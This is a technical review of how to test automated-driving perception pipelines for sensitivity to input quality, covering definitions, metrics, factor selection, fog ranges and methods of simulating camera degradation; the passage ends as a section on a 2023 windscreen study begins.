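# Sensitivity analysis of deep perception pipelines to input data quality: methods and limits

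## Perception pipelines, input quality and what sensitivity means

A perception pipeline is the part of an automated machine that turns camera images, lidar point clouds or radar returns into a description of the surroundings. In an automated car, the description is mostly a list of vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles with their positions and speeds. The planner uses this list to choose the car's path. The core of a modern pipeline is a deep neural network, a function with very many parameters that developers fit to labelled examples. Much of the training and testing uses clear data, but the cars also drive in fog, at dusk and with dirt on the lens.

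Sensitivity analysis measures how a perception pipeline's output changes with the quality of its input. The technique is older than deep learning, and modellers in engineering, ecology and economics use it to find which uncertain inputs most affect a prediction. Most published work on perception concerns automated driving, though satellite imaging, factory inspection and robotics use similar pipelines and have the same problem.

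### From sensor to planner

Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated driving, has public documentation detailed enough to follow one measurement through the whole pipeline. A camera frame starts as light passing through a lens onto an image sensor, which typically records one colour per pixel. A signal processor then fills in the missing colours, suppresses noise and compresses the range of brightness. In the camera-only setup of Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the frame then goes to a network called BEVDet, which takes images from six cameras and outputs three-dimensional boxes, each with a class such as car or pedestrian and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below 0.2.

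A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each takes to return, so one sweep yields a cloud of points. The steps in Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* remove points that fall on the car's own body and mirrors, correct the distortion caused by the car's motion during the sweep, filter outliers and merge the clouds from all the lidars on board. The detection network, CenterPoint, works on a grid of 480 by 480 cells, each 0.32 m wide, that reaches 76.8 m from the car on each side. It too outputs scored boxes, here with a cut-off of 0.35. In parallel, a simpler program removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters, which catches some obstacles that the network misses.

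Detectors often place several boxes on one object. When two boxes overlap by more than a set limit, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps only the one with the higher score.

Autoware's tracker combines detections from different sensors, a step called fusion. Each detector sends its bounding boxes on a separate channel, and the tracker accepts up to twelve channels. The tracker predicts where every known object should now be, matches new boxes to those predictions, updates positions and speeds, drops stale tracks and starts new ones. It publishes the result ten times a second, even when one detector has delivered nothing. Another module then predicts each object's path from the lanes on the map, and the planner uses those predictions.

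Other designs fuse sensor data earlier, inside the network, which changes how a fault spreads. BEVFusion, a camera-lidar network that Autoware supports, starts detecting only after every camera has sent an image. It then uses the latest image from each camera, however old. The designers advise against such methods where camera data often drops out.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in what the planner receives, whatever the pipeline's design. The information may be wrong about an object's state (too low a speed, say), its existence (a missed pedestrian or a ghost object) or its class (a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist).

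### What input quality means

The IEEE automotive image-quality standard (2025) provides an agreed vocabulary for cameras, covering flare, noise, dynamic range, flicker, geometry and spatial frequency response, which describes how well fine detail survives the optics. Lidar quality depends on how many points land on an object, how exact their distances are, and how many points come from raindrops or other things that should not make the vehicle brake. Radar sends out radio waves and records their reflections. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, notes that metal reflects these waves strongly while wood is almost transparent to them. Radar quality therefore depends largely on how well weak true echoes can be distinguished from noise and clutter.

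A pipeline with several sensors can also receive poor input when every sensor works perfectly. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, list misalignment between sensors as a main cause of lost performance, along with weather and sensor noise. An uneven road or a drifting clock is enough to make the same pedestrian appear in different places in the camera and lidar data.

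How good an image looks to a person is a weak guide to how well a network will perform on it. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes perceptual quality and task performance as coupled but not interchangeable. A restoration filter can make an image look better without improving detection, and the same nominal level of degradation can affect two networks differently. Quality has to be measured as a property of the data, and experiments then have to test whether losing it affects performance.

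### Sensitivity, robustness and uncertainty

Sensitivity is how much an output changes when a factor changes over a stated range. A factor is one adjustable property of the input, such as blur width or fog density. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines sensitivity similarly, as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. Statisticians often use the term more narrowly. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) reserve it for apportioning the uncertainty of an output among the uncertain inputs, and they complain that modellers confuse it with uncertainty analysis. If a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 over a winter, an uncertainty analysis would find that range, and a sensitivity analysis might find that fog accounts for most of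 it.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, uses the word in a third way, measuring sensitivity by how much five detectors disagree on the same stop sign. Disagreement tends to rise as conditions worsen. But the method sets any score below 0.20 to zero, so if fog pushes all five scores below that threshold, disagreement is also zero. The failure is then visible only in the mean score, which the study considers alongside disagreement.

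Robustness adds the requirement that performance stay above a stated level over a stated range of degradation. Suppose the required detection score is 0.65. Detector A scores 0.80 in clear air and 0.66 in dense fog, while detector B scores 0.62 and 0.60. A is more accurate in clear air but also more sensitive, since its score drops by 0.14 and B's by only 0.02. A is still robust because it stays above 0.65, whereas B falls short even in clear air. Many definitions use only the size of the drop. *REOBench* (2025), a benchmark for satellite imaging, uses the expected drop over a set of corruptions. One method in a draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), counts a system as robust if its drop stays below a preset threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, B would pass and A would fail. For a vehicle that has to stop for pedestrians,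 the level reached is surely more relevant than the size of the drop.

The requirement also needs to specify which kinds of input change it covers. A model may cope with one kind and fail completely on another, so "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to test, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues in discussing the European Union's AI Act.

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, in which an attacker, or a search algorithm standing in for one, looks for the small input change that does the most damage. A network barely affected by random noise can still fail on a deliberately chosen pattern of the same strength. Evidence about one kind of robustness does not transfer easily to the other. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that training a network against adversarial inputs may reduce its robustness to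 some corruptions.

Sensitivity is also different from the uncertainty that the pipeline reports about its own output. A detector may be wrong in fog and still report high confidence. Abrecht and colleagues warn that the usual confidence scores are not probabilities of being right, because they assume a fixed list of classes and the world has no such list. The documentation of an older version of Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint* similarly cautions that the field named "existence probability" holds the network's classification confidence.

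### Local and global analysis

A local analysis examines small changes around one operating point. Its basic form is the partial derivative ∂y/∂x, the rate at which output y changes with factor x while every other factor is held fixed. It takes little computation, but it assumes that the system is almost linear around that point, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) observes. A global analysis varies the factors together over their whole ranges.

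Local sensitivity analysis can miss a large drop in performance. In a toy example, blur b and darkness d each range from 0 to 1, and a detector's score is 0.9 − 0.4bd. At the clean point, where b = d = 0, both first partial derivatives are zero, so a local analysis would find that neither blur nor darkness affects the score. Yet the score falls to 0.5 when both equal 1, because blur and darkness lower it only in combination.

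Besides extra runs, global analysis generally requires a probability distribution over the inputs, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. The results depend on the distribution chosen. If b and d are independent and uniformly distributed, the toy detector's mean score is 0.80. If darkness is instead zero nine times in ten and uniformly distributed otherwise, the mean is 0.89. Sobol indices, which divide the variance of an output among the factors and their interactions, also depend on the input distribution.

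"Local" can also refer to the image. In ISO/IEC's usage, a local robustness property covers variations of a single sample, such as every rotation of one car photograph by up to 5 degrees. The slope of an average score at zero blur is local in blur, but it summarises thousands of images and so gives no guarantee about any single image.

### Three measures of the output

Average precision (AP) scores a detector on one class of object, and mAP is the mean of AP over classes. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs four boxes. Ranked by score, they are right, right, wrong and right. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three correct boxes. Each of those boxes finds a quarter of the pedestrians and the missed pedestrian contributes nothing, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. If fog pushes the last correct box below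 the score cut-off, AP falls to 0.50.

Measured sensitivity depends heavily on how the metric decides whether a predicted box is correct. Many benchmarks require enough overlap with the true box, but mAP on nuScenes, a large public driving dataset, uses the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground, as Song and colleagues describe. A degradation that shrinks every predicted box without moving its centre could therefore leave nuScenes mAP unchanged.

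Mean intersection over union (mIoU) applies to networks that label every pixel. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share by the number they cover together, then averages the results across classes. If an image has 80 pixels of road and 20 of pedestrian, and the network labels half the pedestrian as road and everything else correctly, the ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, for road and 10/20, or 0.50, for the pedestrian. The mIoU is 0.69, although 90% of the pixels are correct. Such averages treat all errors within a class alike, and Abrecht and colleagues object that nearby objects usually matter more to safety than distant ones.

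Expected calibration error compares a detector's confidence with its success rate. If 80 boxes have a confidence of 0.9 and 72 are right, the two match. If another 20 have a confidence of 0.6 and only 8 are right, the gap is 0.2. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the boxes gives an error of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The calculation includes only boxes that the detector produced, so a detector that misses half the pedestrians can still be perfectly calibrated. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images, tracks the change in calibration error under corruption separately from the loss of accuracy. Because it uses the absolute change, it also counts an improvement in calibration as degradation.

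### Why a smooth change can have an abrupt effect

A detector's output can change abruptly even when the network's score changes continuously. If a pedestrian's lidar score is 0.80 in clear air and falls steadily as fog thickens, a detector with a cut-off of 0.35 still outputs a box at 0.36 but none at 0.34. Duplicate removal can also cause jumps. If two overlapping boxes score 0.61 and 0.60, a little noise can reverse their order, and the object's reported position then switches to that of the other box.

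A pipeline can also apply several thresholds in sequence. In the stop-sign study by Vassilev and colleagues, when one detector's score slips from 0.20 to 0.19, it is counted as zero, which lowers the average of the five scores by 0.04 instead of 0.002. That average must then reach 0.75 while the car is still more than 25.55 m from the sign, the stopping distance assumed for 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt. The networks themselves can also respond sharply to small input changes. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that flicker in and out of detection across nearly identical video frames, which makes downstream tracking difficult.

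Derivatives are of little use on such an output because they are zero on either side of the step and undefined at it. Averages mislead because they smooth out the step. Thousands of objects cross the cut-off at different fog densities, so mAP declines gradually. A response curve, which plots a score against the severity of one factor, can therefore be smooth even when each object is lost suddenly.

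Whether a lost bounding box matters depends on what the car does next. Open-loop tests score outputs on recorded data, where every trajectory is fixed, so engineers can run many algorithms on the same drive. In closed-loop tests, the system's actions change what it senses next. A car that detects a pedestrian late is closer by then, so the pedestrian is larger in the image and easier to detect, but the car has less distance to brake.

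The automotive safety standard ISO 21448, which Abrecht and colleagues follow, describes these events as a causal chain. A triggering condition such as fog activates a weakness in the network, the weakness produces a faulty output, and the faulty output may lead to hazardous behaviour. A sensitivity test usually covers only part of that chain, often by measuring how artificial fog changes an average score. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its use, must cover the whole chain, from real fog to the system's actual behaviour. What must an engineer vary, measure and check before a sensitivity result can count as safety evidence?

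## Deciding which factors to vary, how far, and what to measure

Before running a sensitivity test, an engineer has to decide what claim to test, which factors to vary, over what ranges, with what distribution, which output to measure, and what value of that output counts as a pass. Each decision narrows the options for the next. The engineer has to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that the system meets.

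### Stating the claim

A claim that a detector is robust to fog is testable only if it specifies a distance, a fog density and an error rate. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) give an example of a more specific requirement. When the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions, under a listed set of conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that engineers should write performance and robustness requirements together. The listed conditions come from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites two standard taxonomies for describing it, ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883.

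The distance at which the detector must find pedestrians depends on the car's speed. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs 22 m for an emergency stop. Testers can therefore plan a test around the requirement that, at 30 km/h, the detector must find pedestrians up to 22 m away in any fog in which the car may drive.

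### Finding the factors

Reliability engineers use a parameter diagram, or P-diagram, to list whatever can push a system away from its ideal behaviour. Its five headings are differences between manufactured units, change over time, usage, environment, and interactions with other systems. *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, 2020) applies the diagram to lidar and lists 16 "noise factors", including variation between laser diodes, mechanical wear, lens damage, weather and interference from other lidars. It also identifies which raw quantity each factor changes (the returned intensity, the time of flight, the beam angle or the coordinates of the point), so an engineer knows where in the data to introduce the disturbance.

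The same group, Li, Chan and colleagues (2022), then classified 30 camera noise factors in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*. Shahbeigi and colleagues combine that list with situation coverage, a method that divides the conditions a system may meet into a grid and checks which cells the evidence covers. Experts first select the factors relevant to the operational design domain, give each two or three states, and record dependencies, such as that between a vehicle impact and a misplaced camera. The method then lists the combinations of states within each of the five factor types, one per row, and each row becomes the list of conditions in one safety requirement. The six usage factors alone have 144 combinations, which the dependencies reduce to 108, and the five grids together have 252 rows.

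The grids stay this small because they combine factors only within a type. Crossing all five types would produce about 80 million rows. But Li and colleagues found that factors of different types can interact. When they combined an obstructed lens (a usage factor) with windscreen distortion (a system interaction), the joint loss of performance differed from the sum of the separate losses.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work. One option, from *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), is to spend a limited test budget on high-risk cases such as crowds and small or partly hidden pedestrians. The same detector had a recall (the share of real pedestrians it found) of 4.5% on randomly chosen frames and 12.7% on the high-risk ones. The higher score is not evidence of greater robustness, because the selected frames contained more pedestrians and the detector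 had predicted at least one pedestrian in more of them.

The factors experts list depend on what they have encountered and where their analysis starts. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that their list omits surface reflections that produce ghost objects. Its environmental entries are sensor saturation, extreme temperature and low light. Fog and rain are missing, perhaps because the analysis begins at the camera rather than in the air in front of it. They also exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, since these do not alter the image. That is reasonable for a network that processes single images, but late or missing frames can degrade the output of a tracker or fusion network.

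The definitions of the states can also make a test circular. A "high" lens scratch is defined as one that impairs object detection, so a test cannot use that category to find out whether scratches impair detection. The scratch has to be measured independently of detection, for example by its width or the share of the lens it covers.

Experts can also misjudge what a factor affects. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, added "robustness layers" to its 2026 tests. Some, including rain, fog, dirt and darkness at 1 lux, are meant to challenge perception. Others, such as small changes in the target's heading, are meant to challenge only the control logic. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues found in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that changes in heading also lowered a camera's detection rate at 100 to 150 m. A short pilot test is therefore worthwhile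 even for factors that experts expect not to affect perception.

Checklists make the search for factors less dependent on memory. CV-HAZOP, a hazard checklist for computer vision, has 1,470 entries that cover the light source, the medium, the object, the observer and the algorithm. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image can represent. Of 50 transformations in two public image libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list. Ceccarelli and Secci (2022) instead went through the components of a vehicle camera and asked how each could fail and with what effect. Neither approach determines how strong each disturbance should be.

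### Where ranges come from

Sensor data sheets are the quickest source of noise levels to test. The radar that Perez and colleagues tested has a specified accuracy of ±0.4 m in its far range, which extends to 250 m, and ±0.1 m in its near range. These figures suggest how far to vary position noise for a clean, working sensor, but not for one covered with mud.

The model that generates the degradation also limits how far a factor can be varied. Chan simulated rain only up to 7 mm/h because the measurements behind the lidar rain model go no higher. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) added rain to camera images at up to 200 mm/h. The wider range is useful only if the rendering remains realistic at the higher intensities.

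Field measurements capture real conditions but often lack a usable scale of their severity. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) notes that real fog datasets typically lack visibility labels, so their images can't be placed on a response curve. Fog chambers provide these labels. In the French chamber described in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), visibility starts at about 10 m and rises past 300 m as the fog clears. The chamber is only 30 m long, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), so it can test a detection distance of 22 m but not 50 m. Even controlled fog is patchy. In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), visibility at one setting varied between 17 and 23 m.

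Weather records can show how often conditions occur, but their categories were not designed for sensors. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, while a French road standard sets the limit at 400 m. The densest class on the British scale, described in *DMRVisNet* (2021), covers everything below 50 m, so a record in that class does not distinguish 45 m from 15 m. Rain is even harder to specify. Jones, Dudley and colleagues (2020) explain in *Proof of Concept Study*, a report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, that "heavy rain" must be defined in space and time as well as intensity, because it affects the vehicle, its sensors and the road infrastructure in linked ways.

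### Why "severity 3" needs a unit

Benchmarks come with preset ranges, often five numbered levels per corruption. Each number is only an index into a list of software settings, so the same level can degrade an image by different amounts under different corruptions. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* measures each level's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the degraded image departs further from the original. In one widely used set of corruptions, severity 3 corresponds to 26.7 dB for JPEG compression, 22.2 dB for defocus blur and 12.3 dB for fog. For a corruption that warps the image, PSNR rises from 12.8 dB at severity 2 to 18.7 dB at severity 3, so the nominally stronger level changes the pixels less.

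PSNR is still not a physical unit, so to relate a test to operation, the engineer needs a quantity that someone can also measure on the road. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a benchmark for finding people in drone images, provides such quantities for some corruptions. Its severity 3 for low light leaves 4.5% of the original light, a loss of about 4.5 photographic stops. Severity 3 motion blur is a 100-pixel smear in one dataset and a 16-pixel smear in the other, because the blur scales with the frame. Most people in both datasets occupy boxes with the area of a square 32 to 96 pixels wide, so the 100-pixel smear is longer than the side of any such square, and the 16-pixel smear is at most half that side.

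Visibility in fog can be converted to the contrast an object keeps at a given distance. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset, define visibility V as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast. If α is the rate at which fog removes light per metre, then V = (ln 20)/α, and the share of contrast left at distance d is e^(−αd) = 20^(−d/V). The table gives this share at 22 m for three sets of synthetic fog: Foggy Cityscapes, FogDrive, and the fog that *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* adds to KITTI, another driving dataset.

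| Dataset | Visibility, lightest to densest | Contrast left at 22 m |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 600, 300, 150 m | 90%, 80%, 64% |
| FogDrive | 165, 100, 50 m | 67%, 52%, 27% |
| KITTI with added fog | 75, 50, 30 m | 42%, 27%, 11% |

The densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes is about as thick as the lightest in FogDrive, so a detector could pass all three Foggy Cityscapes levels without being tested in the fog most likely to hide a pedestrian 22 m away.

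Each factor needs its own response curve, because factors measured in the same units can still differ in difficulty. At severity 3 in AegisBench, smoke and dust leave almost the same overall image contrast, but one detector found 39% of people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

### Ranges that people tolerate

Hu and colleagues base their ranges on human vision. They reason that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. They measure the change with an image-quality index, on a scale from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for complete loss. In their experiments, about 2,000 participants viewed images for 200 milliseconds each and chose whether each one contained a car. For each of eight transformations, they then estimated the change at which human accuracy dropped significantly. The limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.87 for brightness and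 0.48 for colour jitter.

A model meets the requirement if its average accuracy over that range is no lower than on the original images. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met the requirement with 95% confidence, although many of the shortfalls were below one percentage point. A companion requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labelled images.

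ImageNet-C, a standard corruption benchmark, covers less than the range people tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, and more than that range for brightness. This can change which model ranks best. On a related benchmark of small images, one model ranked first of seven under JPEG compression but fifth when the tests covered the range people tolerate. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 14 corruptions and found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier benchmarks had indicated.

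Each of these limits applies to one task and one kind of image. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on the small images. Recognising a car in a fifth of a second also differs from watching a road for pedestrians. More importantly, human tolerance is a poor upper limit for a safety test. If the operational design domain includes fog in which people overlook pedestrians, the car still has to detect them, slow down or stop operating.

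### A worked example: a pedestrian in fog

Suppose the car may drive at 30 km/h when visibility is at least 50 m. The claim requires detection up to 22 m, and the factor to vary is visibility in metres. A sensible test range is 300 m down to 30 m, which extends below the 50 m limit to show how much margin remains. That margin may be small. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), once visibility fell below 40 m, none of four lidars could detect a target reflecting 90% of the light from anywhere close to 25 m away.

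The levels of each factor should be closely spaced where performance is likely to drop. A drone detector in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) lost most of its recall between light and moderate fog, so comparing only clear air with heavy fog would not have shown where the failure began.

The settings also need a sampling distribution. Hu and colleagues sampled theirs uniformly, but they caution that the right distribution depends on the application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. The meaning of "uniform" also depends on which variable is sampled. If visibility is uniform between 30 and 300 m, 11% of tests have visibility below 60 m. If α is uniform over the same range of fog, 56% do. The choice of distribution affects Sobol indices and any average score. Estimating risk in operation requires the exposure distribution,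 which is how often each visibility occurs. A claim about every visibility down to 50 m does not depend on the distribution, provided that each level has enough tests.

The analysis should measure recall by distance. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for warning visually impaired pedestrians about obstacles, uses recall because a false alarm causes an unnecessary vibration, while a miss can mean the user walks into something. For a car, needless braking is also dangerous, so false detections need a separate limit. Recall is particularly suitable for fog because the failures in the drone study came from missed objects, while the remaining boxes were well placed at every fog level.

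Perez and colleagues report detection rates in 10 m distance bands, which suits this claim. But their rate counts only moments when the sensor produces an output, so a sensor that stopped producing output in fog would not score worse for it. The pedestrian test should count moments without output as misses. It should also report the last few metres separately, perhaps 18 to 22 m, because easy detections at close range would otherwise raise the average.

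Two thresholds need to be set before testing. One is the detector's confidence cut-off, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose on clean validation data and then freeze, as a deployed system would. The other is the acceptance threshold, for example a recall of at least 0.95 in every distance band at every visibility from 50 m upwards. The acceptance threshold should come from an analysis of how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate, and it also determines the size of the test. To show with 95% confidence that recall exceeds 0.95, the detector must find 59 out of 59 pedestrians in each band at each visibility level. The encounters must be independent, because consecutive video frames of one person nearly repeat the same test.

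Reporting only mAP could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a test contains 500 pedestrians at a visibility of 50 m, 100 of them within 22 m, and compares two detectors that produce no false boxes. Detector A finds all 100 nearby pedestrians and 150 of the distant ones, so its AP is 250/500, or 0.50. Detector B finds 85 nearby and 225 distant pedestrians, for an AP of 0.62. If both score 0.80 on cars, the only other class, mAP is 0.65 for A and 0.71 for B. B has the higher mAP but fails the requirement because it misses 15% of the pedestrians within stopping distance. A meets the requirement, at least for the 22 m zone as a whole.

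mAP is sensitive to fog, and in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) it closely followed the fall in recall. But it does not show which objects the detector lost. A benchmark's rules for choosing pedestrians can also hide dangerous misses. Feifel and colleagues show that a standard test subset, which filters pedestrians by visible area and height in pixels, can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car.

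## Degrading camera images

The fog test for pedestrians needs the same scenes at many visibility levels, which engineers can rarely record on real roads, so they degrade images instead. They can edit the pixels of a finished image, model the optics and the sensor, render the scene in a simulator, or put real glass, water or dirt in front of a camera. More realistic methods usually require more resources, and even they leave out some effects.

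### Four ways to degrade an image

Pixel-level corruptions take almost no effort to produce. A software library returns a degraded copy of a finished image at a chosen severity level, and the original labels still apply because no object has moved. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built many of the 19 degradations in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving* this way. They added uniform noise with a standard deviation of 25, 50 or 75 brightness levels, applied JPEG compression at three strengths, and blended ready-made raindrop masks into the frame.

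The damage does not always rise with the severity level. One network for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, scored 35, 48 and 37 out of 100 on panoptic quality, the usual measure, at three increasing levels of droplets. The mud recipe uses fewer patches as they get larger, so PSNR was slightly lower at the mildest level than at the most severe. Simple image editing also ignores distance, although fog hides a distant car more than a near one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a fog model based on a depth map, in a version that follows object edges more closely.

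Physical models simulate how light passes through the lens and onto the sensor. They need only modest computation, but they require lens measurements and sensor calibration. Their severity settings have physical units, and their blur has a realistic shape. Standard blur corruptions often spread each point of light over a uniform disc. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) criticise this as too simple in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, because real lenses produce many other shapes. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) matched lens-derived blurs to disc blurs on several optical and image-quality metrics, so that they differed mainly in shape and colour. Networks were more robust to some shapes than others, so a disc alone is a poor test of focus problems. Physical models also omit some real effects. *Towards Universal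 Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) places every object at infinity, so its simulated blur cannot change with distance.

Once someone has built a scene, a simulator can repeat it under any light or weather, with exact labels for every pixel. Its weak point is fidelity. Wang, Zhao and colleagues judge that CARLA, an open driving simulator, reproduces the degradations of automotive cameras poorly. *Data Quality Matters* (2025) found that simulating a scene in a 3D environment can itself change detection and segmentation performance, so a simulated test needs its own clear-weather baseline. Generative networks that turn day images into night images don't require building scenes, but they offer no simple way to control severity. A few of the night images that Wang, Zhao and colleagues generated remained almost as bright as day.

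Physical changes in front of the camera automatically produce the correct optics, noise and processing. But each pane of glass provides only one setting, and the engineer has to record the scene again for the next. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, rule out an experiment with thousands of real cameras and windscreens, and propose measuring glass in the laboratory and using the results to build realistic optical models. They also warn that sharpness measurements from two sites are hard to compare, even when the set-ups are nominally the same.

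### Why the order of the steps matters

As *ILLRAW* (2026) describes, the image signal processor turns the sensor's digitised output, called a raw image, into the finished image. Each degradation enters at a particular point between the lens and the finished image, and every later step alters that degradation.

When a sharp lens projects a pattern finer than the pixel grid, such as a distant fence, the recorded image shows false coarse stripes, an effect called aliasing. Lens blur removes the fine pattern before the pixels sample it, so no stripes appear. Blurring the recorded image in software can only smear stripes that are already there.

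Defocus blurs an image before most of the noise enters, so blurring a finished image makes it unrealistically clean. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 6 brightness levels and is independent from pixel to pixel. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces the noise to 6/√9 = 2. An out-of-focus camera would still have noise of 6, because defocus does not affect the electronics.

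Blur also has to be computed on light intensities, but finished images store them on a nonlinear scale. Suppose blur spreads the light from a pixel of intensity 1 evenly between that pixel and a black neighbour, so that each has intensity 0.5. On a typical scale, where the stored value is the intensity to the power 1/2.2, both pixels should hold 0.73. Software that averages the stored values instead gives both pixels 0.5, which makes the glow around headlights too dim.

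For noise, the basic model follows from counting photons. They arrive at random, so a pixel that detects N of them on average has a variance of N. If the camera records α units per detected photon, the signal is S = αN and its variance is α²N, or αS. The electronics add a roughly constant variance β, which gives

variance = αS + β.

With α = 0.4 and β = 5, a dark patch with a signal of 10 has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. A bright patch with a signal of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 20. The bright patch has more noise, but its signal is about 50 times its noise, compared with 3.3 times in the dark patch.

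The image signal processor reverses the pattern in absolute noise, leaving more in the dark patch than in the bright one. If the raw scale ends at 4,000 and the processor applies the 1/2.2 power, the noise in the finished image is about 2.3 levels out of 255 in the dark patch and 1.2 in the bright one. Adding noise of equal strength to every finished pixel matches neither the raw pattern nor the processed one. The processor's demosaicing step, which fills in missing colours, also spreads each random error into a small blotch, and a denoising step may then remove part of it. Noise added to the finished image skips both steps, so it stays independent from pixel to pixel.

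The error can be large in simulated low light. Multiplying a recorded signal of 1,000 by 0.01 gives the right brightness, 10, but reduces the noise from 20 to 0.2, when it should be 3. To simulate light reduced to a fraction k of its original level, the tester has to scale the raw image by k and then add noise with variance k(1 − k)αS + (1 − k²)β, where S is the original signal.

*RAW-Adapter* (2025) includes a benchmark, RAW-Bench, that applies light, weather, blur and sensor corruptions to raw images, whereas most earlier benchmarks corrupted processed images. RAW-Bench leaves out faults in the image processor, such as a wrong white balance. *RAWild* (2026) notes that hardware differences change raw images far more than processed ones, so raw tests also transfer less easily between cameras.

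Gaussian noise was the most damaging factor in the study by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, reducing one network's panoptic quality from 67 to 7 at the highest noise level. They concede that this noise is hard to link to real automotive conditions. The drop is evidence that the network tolerates this method of adding noise badly, but it may be a poor guide to performance when driving at night.

### From a wavefront to a blurred image

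Light from a distant point arrives as a nearly flat wave, but an imperfect windscreen delays some parts of it more than others. The wavefront error W is the resulting difference in optical path length at each point of the lens opening. Opticians write it as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials, W = Σ cₙZₙ, where the coefficient cₙ is the strength of shape Zₙ.

Of the first three terms, the constant leaves the image unchanged and the two tilts shift it. The next three terms blur it. Defocus blurs it equally in every direction, while the two kinds of astigmatism focus light differently along two perpendicular axes. In oblique astigmatism, those axes lie on the diagonals.

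The calculation from W to a blurred image has four steps:

1. Build a function that equals exp(2πiW/λ) inside the lens opening and zero outside it, where λ is the wavelength of the light.
2. Take its Fourier transform and square the magnitude. The result is the point-spread function (PSF), the small spot that the camera makes of a single point of light.
3. Replace every point of the clear image with a copy of the PSF, scaled to that point's brightness, and add the copies up. This operation is a convolution.
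4. Take the magnitude of the PSF's Fourier transform and divide it by its value at zero frequency. This gives the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of contrast that survives at each level of fine detail.

Engineers measure the MTF of a real camera by photographing a straight edge between dark and light, tilted slightly against the pixel grid. Each row of pixels crosses the edge at a slightly different position, so the rows combined give a brightness profile across the edge in steps finer than a pixel. The slope of that profile gives the spread of the blur across the edge, and the Fourier transform of the slope gives the MTF in that direction.

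### The 2023 windscreen study

Developers often record training data with one car model and then install the network in cars with different windscreens. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor, 2023) examines how much the difference in glass affects the network, and whether the industry's usual optical measurements can detect that effect. The problem is growing because telephoto cameras with fine pixels resolve blur that older cameras could not.

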